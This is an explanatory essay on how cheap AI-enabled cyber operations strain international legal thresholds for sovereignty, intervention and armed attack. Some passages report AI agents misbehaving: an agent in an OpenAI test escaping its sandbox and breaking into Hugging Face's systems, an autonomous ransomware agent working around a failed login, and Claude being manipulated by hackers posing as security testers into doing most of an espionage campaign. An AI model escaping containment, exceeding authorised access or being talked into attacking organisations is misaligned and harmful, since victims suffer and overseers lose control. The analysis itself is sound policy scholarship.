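# International Legal Thresholds and the Falling Cost of AI-Enabled Operations

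## The legal thresholds and the idea that they depend on cost

International law sorts hostile conduct between states by gravity. A government may expel another's diplomats or stop trading with it without breaking any rule. If it disables another country's election computers, it probably acts unlawfully, but the victim may not bomb it in return. Only the gravest conduct, an armed attack, gives the victim the right to use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty at the centre of the modern law on war between states. A legal rule's threshold is the level of harm, gravity or control at which the rule begins to apply.

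States set most of these thresholds when spying, sabotage and attacks required trained people, long preparation and a lot of money, and few governments could mount many operations at once. Cheap drones reduce those needs, as do AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no human direction). Legal scholars therefore ask whether the thresholds alone ever restrained states, or whether the expense of operations also did.

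### From unfriendly acts to armed attack

The Dutch government's *International law in cyberspace*, which ministers sent to parliament in 2019, gives a convenient account of the ladder of legal thresholds. It concerns cyber operations, but the same ladder applies to conduct on land, at sea and in the air.

The lowest category is unfriendly acts that break no rule, such as ending aid or closing an embassy. Breaches of sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory and government, rank above these. The Dutch government regards respect for sovereignty as an obligation in its own right. Its test is based on damage to a state's territorial integrity and interference with functions that belong to its government. The test draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts. Some other states, including the United Kingdom, do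 not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

Unlawful intervention requires coercion, meaning that one state tries to compel another to act or refrain from acting in a matter the target may decide for itself, such as how it runs its elections or which governments it recognises. The Dutch ministers concede that states have not settled exactly what coercion means, but say the aim must be to change the target's behaviour. That would exclude many operations that only steal or cause a nuisance.

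Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, with only three exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack, action authorised by the Security Council, and the consent of the state where the force takes place. Trade embargoes and asset freezes, however severe, have not so far counted as force. The Dutch government judges a cyber operation by its consequences regardless of the means, so it treats malware that wrecks a power station the same as a bomb that does so. It also does not rule out that a cyber operation with very serious financial effects could count as force, even without physical damage.

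An armed attack is the gravest use of force. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case Nicaragua brought over American support for the Contra rebels and American attacks on its ports. The Court separated armed attacks from lesser incidents by their "scale and effects". It found by twelve votes to three that the attacks on Nicaraguan territory in 1983 and 1984 breached the ban on force, and it made separate findings on intervention and sovereignty, which shows that one campaign can break several rules at once. The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua was said to be arming. The Court rejected this claim of self-defence because supplying weapons to rebels may be unlawful but is not an armed attack.

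### What a victim may do in reply

The permitted reply grows stronger as the conduct grows graver, though it does so in only a few steps.

| Conduct | Typical case | Strongest reply open to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Expelling diplomats | Retorsion |
| Breach of sovereignty | Damaging equipment on another state's territory | Countermeasures |
| Unlawful intervention | Coercing a state over its elections | Countermeasures |
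| Use of force below an armed attack | A minor armed clash at a border | Countermeasures, without force |
| Armed attack | A large bombardment | Armed self-defence |

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, so it is available at every level. A countermeasure is a response that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. For example, if a neighbour sabotaged a country's ministries, the country might suspend the neighbour's landing rights under an aviation treaty.

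Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to induce it to comply. Countermeasures suspend an obligation temporarily, and the injured state must, as far as possible, leave itself able to resume performing it. They must also be commensurate with the injury. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafted the articles, warned in its commentary that a state that takes countermeasures based on its own judgment of the wrong does so at its own risk. If it takes them against the wrong government, it breaks international law itself.

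Countermeasures need not take the same form as the act they answer. The Dutch government accepts both cyber and non-cyber countermeasures against a hostile cyber operation, according to Digital Watch's *The Netherlands position on International Law in Cyberspace made public*. A state may also plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act taken to counter a grave and imminent peril, but lawyers interpret that plea narrowly.

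The legal thresholds have two consequences for cheap operations. First, if no rule forbids an intrusion, the victim has no right to take countermeasures, however many intrusions it suffers. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that states that decline to treat sovereignty as a rule may be left with only sanctions and expulsions if a foreign intelligence service copies the files that make up their most valuable AI models (Kurosaki 2026). Second, on the prevailing view, a state that suffers unlawful force short of an armed attack may not use force in response. The United States has long denied that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack.

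The separate duty of due diligence applies even when no foreign government ordered the harm. A state must take reasonable steps when it knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory to violate another state's rights. The Dutch ministers give the example of asking a country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not a state is behind it. The duty applies only if the consequences for the victim are sufficiently serious, and the ministers leave the exact threshold to the facts of each case.

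### How custom makes and changes the rules

The Charter is a treaty, and amending it requires the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Most of the detail about the thresholds therefore comes from customary international law, which consists of general practices that states believe the law requires or allows. A customary rule needs both the practice and the belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments often exchange gifts at state visits, but none believes that the law obliges it to, so no rule results.

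According to Kurosaki, custom depends on consistent practice and *opinio juris* among states specially affected by an issue, which gives particular weight to the main users and targets of cyber operations. National papers like the Dutch one are evidence of what a government believes the law to be, which is one reason governments phrase them so carefully.

Breaking a customary rule does not by itself weaken it. The Court explained in the Nicaragua case that a state confirms a rule when it breaches it and then denies the facts or pleads an exception. A rule weakens when a state claims a right to do what the rule forbids. China denied responsibility for the theft of more than 21 million people's background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015. Russia also denied the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached many organisations through a tampered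 software update. On this reasoning, even if these operations broke a customary rule, neither weakened it.

By the same reasoning, a rule could remain formally intact even if states carried out and denied ten thousand cheap covert operations, though it would then protect almost nobody. States also seem reluctant to restate the rules more precisely. Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that governments keep affirming that the law governs cyber operations in armed conflict but avoid explaining how its core principles apply. He attributed this partly to their reluctance to limit tools they find useful. He was writing about wartime law, where states may have more incentive to stay vague than in peacetime, but the Dutch paper also leaves several peacetime thresholds open.

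### The cost assumption

Conduct below a legal threshold is either not prohibited or does not entitle the victim to the stronger response available above it. The cost assumption is the idea that a rule worked only because the conduct below its threshold was expensive and therefore rare. Cost here includes money, trained staff, time and the danger of capture or death, all of which limit how many operations a government will attempt. For example, a state could tolerate the occasional theft of its files because no foreign service could steal all of them every week.

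The idea that legal thresholds depend on cost can be a historical claim or a functional one. The historical claim is that the governments or judges who shaped a rule had expense in mind, and the evidence for it would be in drafting records and judgments. The functional claim, which is weaker, is that the rule gave tolerable results only while expense limited the number of operations, whether or not its makers considered expense. The evidence for that would be counts of operations and losses.

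Writers on international law rarely state either claim explicitly. Joshua Fiveson, a US Navy officer and lawyer, is an exception. He recalled that when a Chinese warship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, Washington only demanded its return. Fiveson (2020) argued in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* that ships without crews tempt others to seize them and give their owners less reason to fight. He concluded that they could upset "the cost-benefit analysis that often underlies the equilibrium of peace". The cost he had in mind was mainly the risk to human life. He offered a few incidents but did not count how often states interfere with crewed and uncrewed vessels, so his account of incentives is plausible but still needs testing.

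#### The precedent from American surveillance law

Judges have stated the idea most clearly in a different field. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. In 1980s cases about radio beepers, the Court had held that people could not reasonably expect privacy in their movements on public roads.

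In *United States v. Jones*, all nine justices found a search, but for different reasons. Five joined an opinion that rested on the physical attachment of the GPS device to the car, and four endorsed the concurrence by Alito (2012), which rested on the length of the monitoring. Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, an expense that only an unusually important investigation could have justified. GPS made such tracking easy and cheap. He reasoned that society had expected the police not to track a driver for so long in most cases, largely because the police could not, and that the law should now protect that expectation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who also joined the majority, agreed with him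 about long-term tracking, so five justices accepted this part of the argument.

Alito gave no figures. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston, a privacy lawyer, and Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, estimated the cost of following one suspect continuously by different methods. They priced an FBI agent at about $50 an hour and counted wages, fuel and service fees, but not the purchase of equipment, whose cost is shared across many investigations.

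| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit, five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the network operator | $1.25–$5.21 | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 |

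Labour accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost. Tracking with a beeper still takes two agents in a moving car around the clock. A GPS device takes two people an hour to fit and an hour to remove, and extra days of tracking add almost nothing to the cost. Over four weeks, the beeper costs about 62 percent less than the five cars, while GPS costs roughly 770 times less than the cars and nearly 300 times less than the beeper.

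Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb: if a new surveillance technique costs a tenth or less of what the older one cost, it probably violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and courts should require legal safeguards to replace the practical ones that have been lost. This fits the case law, since under the rule GPS tracking probably violates that expectation and beeper tracking does not. They built on the work of two law professors. Harry Surden had argued that physical and technical obstacles act as unwritten rights, and Orin Kerr had described how courts tighten or relax Fourth Amendment protections to restore an earlier balance between police and suspects.

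They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. A more serious weakness is that they compared each technique with the generation just before it. Three successive improvements, each cutting the cost to 40 percent of the last, would reduce the cost of surveillance to about a sixteenth without any one of them meeting the test. Their estimates also leave out the cost of the labour needed to read the data afterwards, which AI now reduces as well.

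The precedent is a limited guide to international law. Alito's opinion was a concurrence, although the Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning about cheap tracking in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), on police access to phone location records. American courts can also adjust the balance themselves, because the Constitution prohibits "unreasonable" searches and leaves judges to decide what that means. International thresholds are instead defined in terms of force, coercion and armed attack, and few disputes reach an international court. The states that would have to change a rule include those that gain most from cheap operations. A suspect cannot put a tracker on the police, but most governments that complain of foreign spying also spy. Some of them may prefer a high threshold that leaves them exposed to foreign spying over a lower one that would bind their own services.

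### New conduct and cheaper conduct

In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, distinguished two ways in which technology changes a legal situation. It can do so directly, by creating new entities or making new behaviour possible, or indirectly, by shifting the incentives or values around behaviour that was already possible.

Crewless ships illustrate the direct route. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so lawyers were unsure whether the rules covered a vessel with nobody aboard, and the remedy was to amend the definition. An intrusion into a foreign ministry's network carried out by AI illustrates the indirect route. The legal answer, whether clear or contested, stays the same when software writes the malicious code, but AI changes how often a government will find the operation worth attempting.

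This is why lawyers can agree that the old rules apply to AI and still disagree about whether those rules are enough. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, found no significant opposition to applying existing law in that domain, including the rules on sovereignty, intervention, force and due diligence. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's 2025 book, Chesterman (2026) approved of the book's restraint on this point: AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, unlike space travel, which opened up new territory. If the cost assumption is right, however, a rule whose wording fits each operation can still fail, because its results depended on there being few operations.

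Maas thought that states might patch the law, which he called legal development, that they might replace parts of it with automated systems, or that the law might erode. He thought patches could in principle address many of the difficulties, but he predicted erosion in key areas because the gaps would be hard to close and because AI gives powerful states capabilities that weaken their reasons to comply. Maas (2021) later listed "differential enabler" and "asymmetric weapon" among the roles AI might play in that process, in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*. He based these arguments on the history of technology and on state incentives, and he made them before AI agents could run a hacking operation.

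Patching the law also has risks. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an early anti-hacking law from the 1980s that, read literally, threatened jail for sharing a password with one's spouse. Similarly, a state that lowered a threshold to cover large numbers of small intrusions could turn its own intelligence officers into lawbreakers, or give other governments legal grounds for countermeasures over trivial incidents.

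### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how price enters. The figures are illustrative and describe no real state. Suppose a government has a budget B for hostile operations, each operation costs c, and each does harm h, which lies below the threshold at which the victim gains some stronger reply. The government can afford B/c operations, so the total harm that never triggers that reply is

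H = h × (B/c) = hB/c.

A budget of $10 million would buy 10 operations at $1 million each, or 1,000 at $10,000 each. If each operation did one-twentieth of the harm needed to cross the threshold, the 10 expensive operations would together do half that amount of harm. The 1,000 cheap ones would together do 50 times that amount, even though no single operation crossed the threshold.

By the same calculation, causing a threshold's worth of harm through smaller operations takes twenty of them. Together they cost $20 million at the old price, which is twice the whole budget, and $200,000 at the new price. The threshold and the victim's rights after each operation are unchanged.

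In the model, total harm H depends on h/c, the harm per dollar, so H would not change if operations became a hundred times cheaper and a hundred times weaker. The model leaves out that targets run out, defenders repair the weaknesses that attackers have used, and some cheap operations will hit systems that nobody values. The budget may also change, since a government might spend more once each dollar achieves more, or might keep the savings. Harm below the threshold of armed attack need not go unanswered, because the victim can take countermeasures if some rule has been broken and can always resort to retorsion. The combined harm matters legally only where the law allows small incidents to count together, and states and scholars dispute whether it does. Some thresholds do not measure harm. Coercion, for example, concerns pressure on a decision, and a thousand acts that coerce nobody do not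 obviously add up to coercion.

Treaties and judgments seldom mention cost, so the assumption that a legal threshold depends on it has to be shown rule by rule. It fails for some rules, such as the ban on force, which covers any weapon, whatever its price. For that ban, the assumption can only concern when the victim may respond with force. Governments have sometimes identified a different unstated assumption in their law. The Government of the Netherlands, for example, traced the difficulty of applying sovereignty online to the "firmly territorial and physical connotations" of the traditional concept, and its discussion of sovereignty does not mention cost. Showing that a rule depended on cost requires evidence of the reasons states or judges gave for leaving the conduct alone, or of how states reacted once it became common.

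## Four views of what cheap operations do to the law

Lawyers, officials and security researchers draw different conclusions from the spread of cheap operations. Some think the existing rules cover them. Others would extend those rules so that small intrusions count for more, and others would write new rules about how states carry out operations. Still others think that law never restrained states much, and that governments should make hostile operations expensive again. The writers do not present themselves as four camps, and several accept parts of more than one view.

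### The existing rules suffice

This view starts from technological neutrality, the principle that international law applies whatever tool a state uses. Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at the University of Essex, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that this principle underlies the prevailing consensus among states that existing law governs military AI.

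The argument that existing law already covers AI-enabled operations usually relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on whether states may ever lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Court found that the UN Charter's provisions on force apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon, and that the principles of humanitarian law also cover weapons invented after those principles took shape. Proponents argue that if nuclear weapons needed no new law on force, neither does software that finds its own way into a network.

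An Australian Army research paper, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, defines an autonomous system as one that pursues a goal without direct or real-time human control. It treats autonomous software as a tool because people still control it in advance, by setting its goal. On this view, the legality of using the software generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects in other states.

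Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant's computers had no connection to outside networks, so the malware had to spread, find the right machines and sabotage them without further orders. Under an effects test, the damage has the same legal weight whether a person or a program chose when to cause it.

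The Australian paper also assumes that states generally know the foreseeable effects of an offensive operation in advance and can design the system to stay within the law. An incident in July 2026 casts some doubt on that assumption. During an internal test at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had intended it to.

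In November 2025 the Army Cyber Institute, a US Army research centre, and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a two-day workshop on whether AI changes how international law applies to cyber operations. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, summarised the workshop in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). The participants observed that AI makes operations harder for victims to detect and could sharply increase their number and success rate. They also expected AI to spread faster in cyber operations than in physical weapons, because cyber operations don't require adapting a robot to each new environment.

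They disagreed about the legal consequences. Some argued that AI is unlikely to change the range of effects a cyber operation can have, so the difference is one of degree, not kind, and existing legal frameworks are generally sufficient. Others replied that the technology was changing too fast for confident predictions, and that the scale and frequency of operations might soon exceed states' capacity to repair vulnerabilities and secure their networks. They wanted scholars to revisit their legal conclusions as capabilities developed. Klonowska concluded in the summary that there are no qualitative differences that would challenge the application of existing law.

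That conclusion has limited scope because the workshop dealt mainly with the law of armed conflict, which already lets warring parties attack each other's military targets as often as they like. Most peacetime thresholds depend on how grave the conduct is, so the number of operations may matter more there. The argument about degree and kind also concerns what a single operation can do, whereas the dissenters worried about how many operations there would be.

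Technological neutrality does not settle that question either. In the 1996 opinion, the Court said it had to consider the unique characteristics of nuclear weapons to apply the general rules correctly. By the same reasoning, a court could apply the old rules to AI and still treat the number of operations AI makes possible as relevant.

### The existing rules should reach further

Some lawyers agree that the old law applies but think that others read it too narrowly. One group wants to count harm cumulatively. The fullest argument for this is Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality*, an August 2026 article about ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Governments increasingly use criminal ransomware gangs for political ends, and *Aggregating Illegality* argues that international law must learn "to count in series rather than in singles". It argues that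 lawyers and officials misjudge such campaigns because they assess each attack alone, so a state can spread severe harm across many small businesses without crossing any threshold.

They see AI agents as the reason for urgency. Gangs have so far had to recruit people to carry out attacks. In July 2026 researchers reported what they called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an AI agent broke into a server, searched for passwords, moved through the network, encrypted the data and wrote the ransom demand. When one login attempt failed, the agent worked around the problem in 31 seconds.

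Under the law of state responsibility, a series of acts can already be wrongful in aggregate, and some states and scholars apply similar reasoning to armed attacks through the doctrine of accumulation of events. The article would extend the doctrine to lesser wrongs, such as breaches of sovereignty. It argues that even people who fear that the doctrine makes war easier should accept this, because a breach of sovereignty does not entitle the victim to use force. But it accepts that a cluster of similar incidents is not enough. The victim must show that the incidents belong together, and the law offers few tests for that.

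Another group would protect states against any intrusion, even one that does no harm. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, declared that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful (Opinio Juris, *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, 2024). *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) supports this position by comparing hacking to flying over a country without permission, which generally violates sovereignty even if the aircraft damages nothing.

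That article relies on the same 1996 opinion as those who think the existing rules suffice. If general rules apply automatically to new technology, so does the general rule on territory, which on the article's reading never required damage. Technological neutrality extends an old rule to new tools, but it doesn't settle what the old rule was, and states disagree about that.

A ban on intrusion as such would still work well when operations become cheap. An attacker that splits one campaign into a thousand small intrusions would commit a thousand breaches, so it would gain nothing by keeping each one small. But the rule would also make most remote espionage unlawful. The comparison with aircraft is also open to dispute, because nothing physical crosses the border in a remote intrusion.

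### New rules should address method, scale and automation

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, thinks reinterpretation will not be enough unless it starts from how states actually compete online. In *Current International Law Is Not an Adequate Regime for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller (2021) argued that the UN Charter and the customs around it reflect a world of conventional and nuclear weapons, where states had clear borders and sought advantage by occasionally using or threatening force or coercion.

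He argued that in cyberspace, networks are interconnected, vulnerabilities are plentiful and states are in constant contact. States gain mainly through exploitation, using code to take advantage of other states' weaknesses, often before the target notices. One of his examples, China's theft of American companies' trade secrets, would be hard to describe as coercion, yet he thinks the cumulative effects of such campaigns can shift the international balance of power. Law built around force and coercion does not cover most of this. He suggested adapting the ban on intervention to cover exploitation, with a campaign's scope and scale helping to determine what is prohibited.

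Fischerkeller acknowledged a difficulty with his proposal. He believes that states must continually exploit their adversaries' vulnerabilities to be secure, so his rule would ban some conduct he considers necessary. States with good intentions might also break the rule by accident. His test is whether a political or economic system still works as the state intended, which seems too loose to separate hacking from, say, aggressive foreign competition.

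Other arguments focus on how an operation is carried out. More than 17,000 customers probably installed the tampered SolarWinds update, and the hackers then opened back doors into the networks of about 40 organisations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said this was not "espionage as usual" because it damaged trust in software that everyone depends on. On this reasoning, the hackers were wrong to expose thousands of bystanders to reach a few dozen targets, whatever they stole. *Cyber Red Flags*, a paper from the European think tank interface, likewise separates political espionage, which states may largely accept, from more aggressive operations such as Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American critical infrastructure.

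States have regulated automation less than any other part of the subject. American policy on autonomous weapons expressly excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, according to the Australian paper, and the UN's talks on autonomous weapons and on cyber operations have proceeded largely without reference to each other. The weapons talks show what a rule about method could look like. Coco reported that the draft text of May 2025 would ban weapons whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control as the law of war requires, and would regulate the rest.

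A similar rule for software might begin with automatic "hack-backs", in which a defensive system strikes the apparent source of an attack without waiting for a person to approve it. To do this lawfully, the system would have to make complex legal and factual judgments, such as who attacked and whether the attack broke a rule. The Australian paper warns that mistakes could escalate a conflict, though it concludes overall that autonomy raises no novel legal issues.

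In the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026), Jeff Biller expects speed to change how armed forces apply the law in wartime. Some AI systems can find and exploit a vulnerability in milliseconds, so lawyers cannot approve each target. He predicts that they will review whole categories of capability through system design, training and testing. A new rule could make such review compulsory in peacetime too, but other states would have trouble verifying compliance. A victim can usually see at least some of the damage to its systems but may be unable to tell how much human supervision the attacker exercised.

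### Law was never the restraint

On 13 December 2020 the US government issued an emergency order over the SolarWinds intrusion, which officials soon blamed on Russia. One senator called it "virtually a declaration of war", and a former White House adviser said the United States must reserve its right to self-defence. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, replied in *Self-Delusion on the Russia Hack*, published in The Dispatch, that the government had "no principled basis to complain", much less retaliate militarily.

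He argued that the operation appeared to be pure espionage, which violates neither international law nor the norms between governments. The United States hacks foreign government networks every day on a huge scale, as Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency (NSA) had shown. American officials had also accepted the practice when they were its victims. After the theft of federal personnel records in 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." The Obama administration classed earlier Russian intrusions into White House and State Department email as traditional espionage and did not retaliate.

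Goldsmith also found little promise in the available responses. Governments had tried sanctions and criminal charges for years without stopping the intrusions. Stronger measures risked escalation, and the United States had more to lose from that because it depended so heavily on poorly defended networks.

The charge of hypocrisy shows that Washington cannot consistently claim that a rule forbids such spying, but a country that does little hacking could still object.

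If law did not hold states back, fear of the risks may have. Monica Kaminska (2021), a researcher at Leiden University, found that the United States responded cautiously to destructive cyber operations because policymakers wanted to avoid blaming the wrong state, causing unintended damage or provoking a counterattack. Her study concerns how a victim responds, so it only indirectly supports the claim that risk also restrains attackers.

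Those who accept this diagnosis usually want to make operations costly for attackers again. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence and resilience are not enough and that sanctions and legal proceedings should impose real consequences on attackers. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House (2026) promised to use all instruments of national power against adversaries to "raise the costs for their aggression". The strategy would also "unleash" private companies by giving them incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). In August, President Trump ordered a programme under which vetted American companies may carry out covert and destructive operations against foreign criminal groups. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* criticises the decision.

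*Brief, Bold and Beautiful*, a reaction to the strategy by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the strategy mixes two aims. It seeks to change adversaries' calculations by threatening consequences, and also simply to find and defeat them. The first aim works only if adversaries expect to face those consequences.

A rough calculation shows how much it would have to pay. The figures are illustrative. Suppose an operation once cost the attacker $1 million and now costs $10,000. If the victim identifies and punishes the attacker with probability p, and the punishment costs the attacker L, then the expected cost of an operation is

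C = $10,000 + pL.

Restoring the old cost of $1 million requires pL to equal $990,000. If the victim punishes half of all operations, each punishment must cost the attacker about $2 million. If it punishes only a tenth, each must cost $9.9 million. Few lawful punishments can be repeated at that level, since a government can expel a particular diplomat only once. Better defences avoid this problem because they raise the cost of breaking in, and the defender does not need to know who the attacker is.

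The law also limits how a government can punish another state. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn Manual project, explained in Just Security's *Russia's SolarWinds Operation and International Law* that a countermeasure must be likely to end the unlawful conduct or secure reparation. Otherwise it is retaliation, so a government that only wants to punish is limited to retorsion, such as sanctions that break no treaty.

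Goldsmith was doubtful about Defend Forward, the American policy of operating inside adversaries' networks to stop attacks at their source, because it required the same intrusions it was partly meant to prevent and had failed to detect the SolarWinds operation. Rather than call for heavier retaliation, he thought it worth exploring mutual restraint, in which the United States would curb some of its own hacking if its adversaries did the same. In another essay he suggested that this might be the least bad approach, although the parties would have to agree on what each would give up and find a way to verify it.

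There is also evidence that legal thresholds influence governments. Schmitt described Russia as skilled at working in the grey zone of the law, where it can achieve the most with the least risk of condemnation or of the stronger responses that a clear breach would allow. A state would have no reason to stay just below a threshold if it did not care about crossing it.

American responses have followed similar lines. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Washington had imposed sanctions over Russian election interference and NotPetya, a destructive malware attack, and had indicted Chinese officers for stealing trade secrets. Washington has tended to keep quiet in public after purely governmental spying. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, called this "strategic silence" in Just Security's *"Strategic Silence" and State-Sponsored Hacking*. But a government that wanted to keep spying would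 behave the same way even if it cared nothing for the law, so the pattern does not show whether law or self-interest explains it.

### Why lower thresholds also license more retaliation

Some lawyers think extending the rules would be dangerous because it would give victims more rights. Eric Jensen and Sean Watts, two American law professors, argued this in 2017 in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*. The duty of due diligence appeals to victims because it lets them act against the country that hosts the attacker's servers, even when they cannot prove who the attacker is.

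The more demanding the duty, however, the more states will fail to meet it. If it required governments to monitor their networks, many developing countries would probably be in breach because they lack the technical means. Every breach permits countermeasures, and Jensen and Watts foresaw tit-for-tat exchanges. They also worried that officials who get used to breaking rules for approved reasons may respect those rules less. The attacker might also move to servers in another country, leaving its former host to suffer the response.

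The same reasoning applies to other ways of lowering a threshold. If every intrusion broke international law, two governments that constantly spied on each other would always have grounds for countermeasures, and cheaper operations would give them more. Even *Aggregating Illegality*, which favours counting small incidents together, warns that without limiting criteria a state could combine unrelated acts to justify unilateral countermeasures.

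This danger is easy to overstate. Countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, so a trivial breach justifies only a modest response. Kaminska's findings suggest that governments often hold back for reasons largely unrelated to their legal rights. Jensen and Watts themselves conceded that nobody knows how much countermeasures weaken states' habit of complying with the law.

States can also lower the threshold for a breach without expanding every option for responding to one. The African Union, for example, bans unauthorised access but also says that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity, even if doing so causes no harm. That would rule out police hacking into a foreign server, though it does not clearly exclude other countermeasures.

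Retaliation under current law carries a similar risk. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that if the United States punished individual Russian hackers for espionage, other governments could do the same to hackers at the NSA or CIA. So the warning about retaliation is not by itself a reason to leave the thresholds where they are.

### What the disagreement turns on

One dispute is about how far costs have fallen. Lawfare reported in 2026 that a single hacker using several AI models had breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and that another in Ethiopia had hacked at least 14 companies. Both struggled to make money from the intrusions. An intelligence service does not need a ransom, but it does have to make use of what it steals. If that remains expensive, the number of operations will grow more slowly than the falling cost of intrusion suggests, and the existing rules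 may remain workable for longer. The cost of defence matters too. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to detect the July 2026 intrusion, in which the escaped agent took about 17,600 actions.

Lawyers also disagree about whether quantity matters legally. Those who think the existing rules suffice hold that a thousand lawful acts normally remain lawful. Goldsmith made a similar assumption when he treated espionage "on a massive scale" as permissible. Eichensehr accepted that espionage alone breaks no international law, but argued that the massive scale of SolarWinds and the risk that the hackers would move on to disruption were reasons for Washington to speak out. This was policy advice, not a claim that the intrusions had become unlawful. Canada goes further and says that a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty even if no single one would.

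Victims' ability to identify the responsible state matters most to those who want to count harm cumulatively or to punish attackers. A victim can add up a hundred incidents only if it can connect them to one another and to a government. *Aggregating Illegality* predicts that AI agents will make this harder, partly because each agent may leave its own operational signature. In the calculation above, a lower chance of identification requires a heavier punishment. A ban on intrusion as such avoids the problem of connecting incidents, though a victim would still need to identify the responsible state.

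The remaining dispute is over whether powerful states will accept tighter rules. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that remote cyber operations involving devices in another country were not in themselves unlawful, particularly when they had little or no effect there (Visek, *International Law and Cyberspace*, 2024). States with large cyber forces have a mixed interest in changing this position, since a lower threshold would also bind their own services. Schmitt observed in *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) that governments interpret the rules both to deter hostile operations and to keep as many responses open as possible.

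Biller reported that some governments prefer voluntary norms because they are flexible. The African Union's position shows that many states would accept a strict rule. But if the states with the largest cyber forces reject that rule, their objections count heavily in whether it becomes customary law, and the intrusions it forbids may continue as often as their budgets allow.

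## How much cheaper operations have become and what still costs effort

Some constraints on hostile operations have eased more than others. Hacking, for example, needs far less labour than it did, while the political consequences of being caught have hardly changed.

| Cost | Cyber operations | Attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Much lower, though the best operators still know the field | Lower |
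| Labour | Much lower | Somewhat lower |
| Time from decision to result | Much lower for theft; little evidence for sabotage | Little changed |
| Equipment | Lower, since many tools are free | Much lower |
| Exposure of people and methods | Mixed | Lower, since no pilot is aboard |
| Political risk | Little changed for each operation | Little changed for each operation |

### How much of the work AI does

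In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, detected hackers using its AI model, Claude, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests.

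People chose the targets and then made four to six decisions in each attempted intrusion, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. They approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take.

Anthropic reported times for two stages of the work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on every four hours of AI work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

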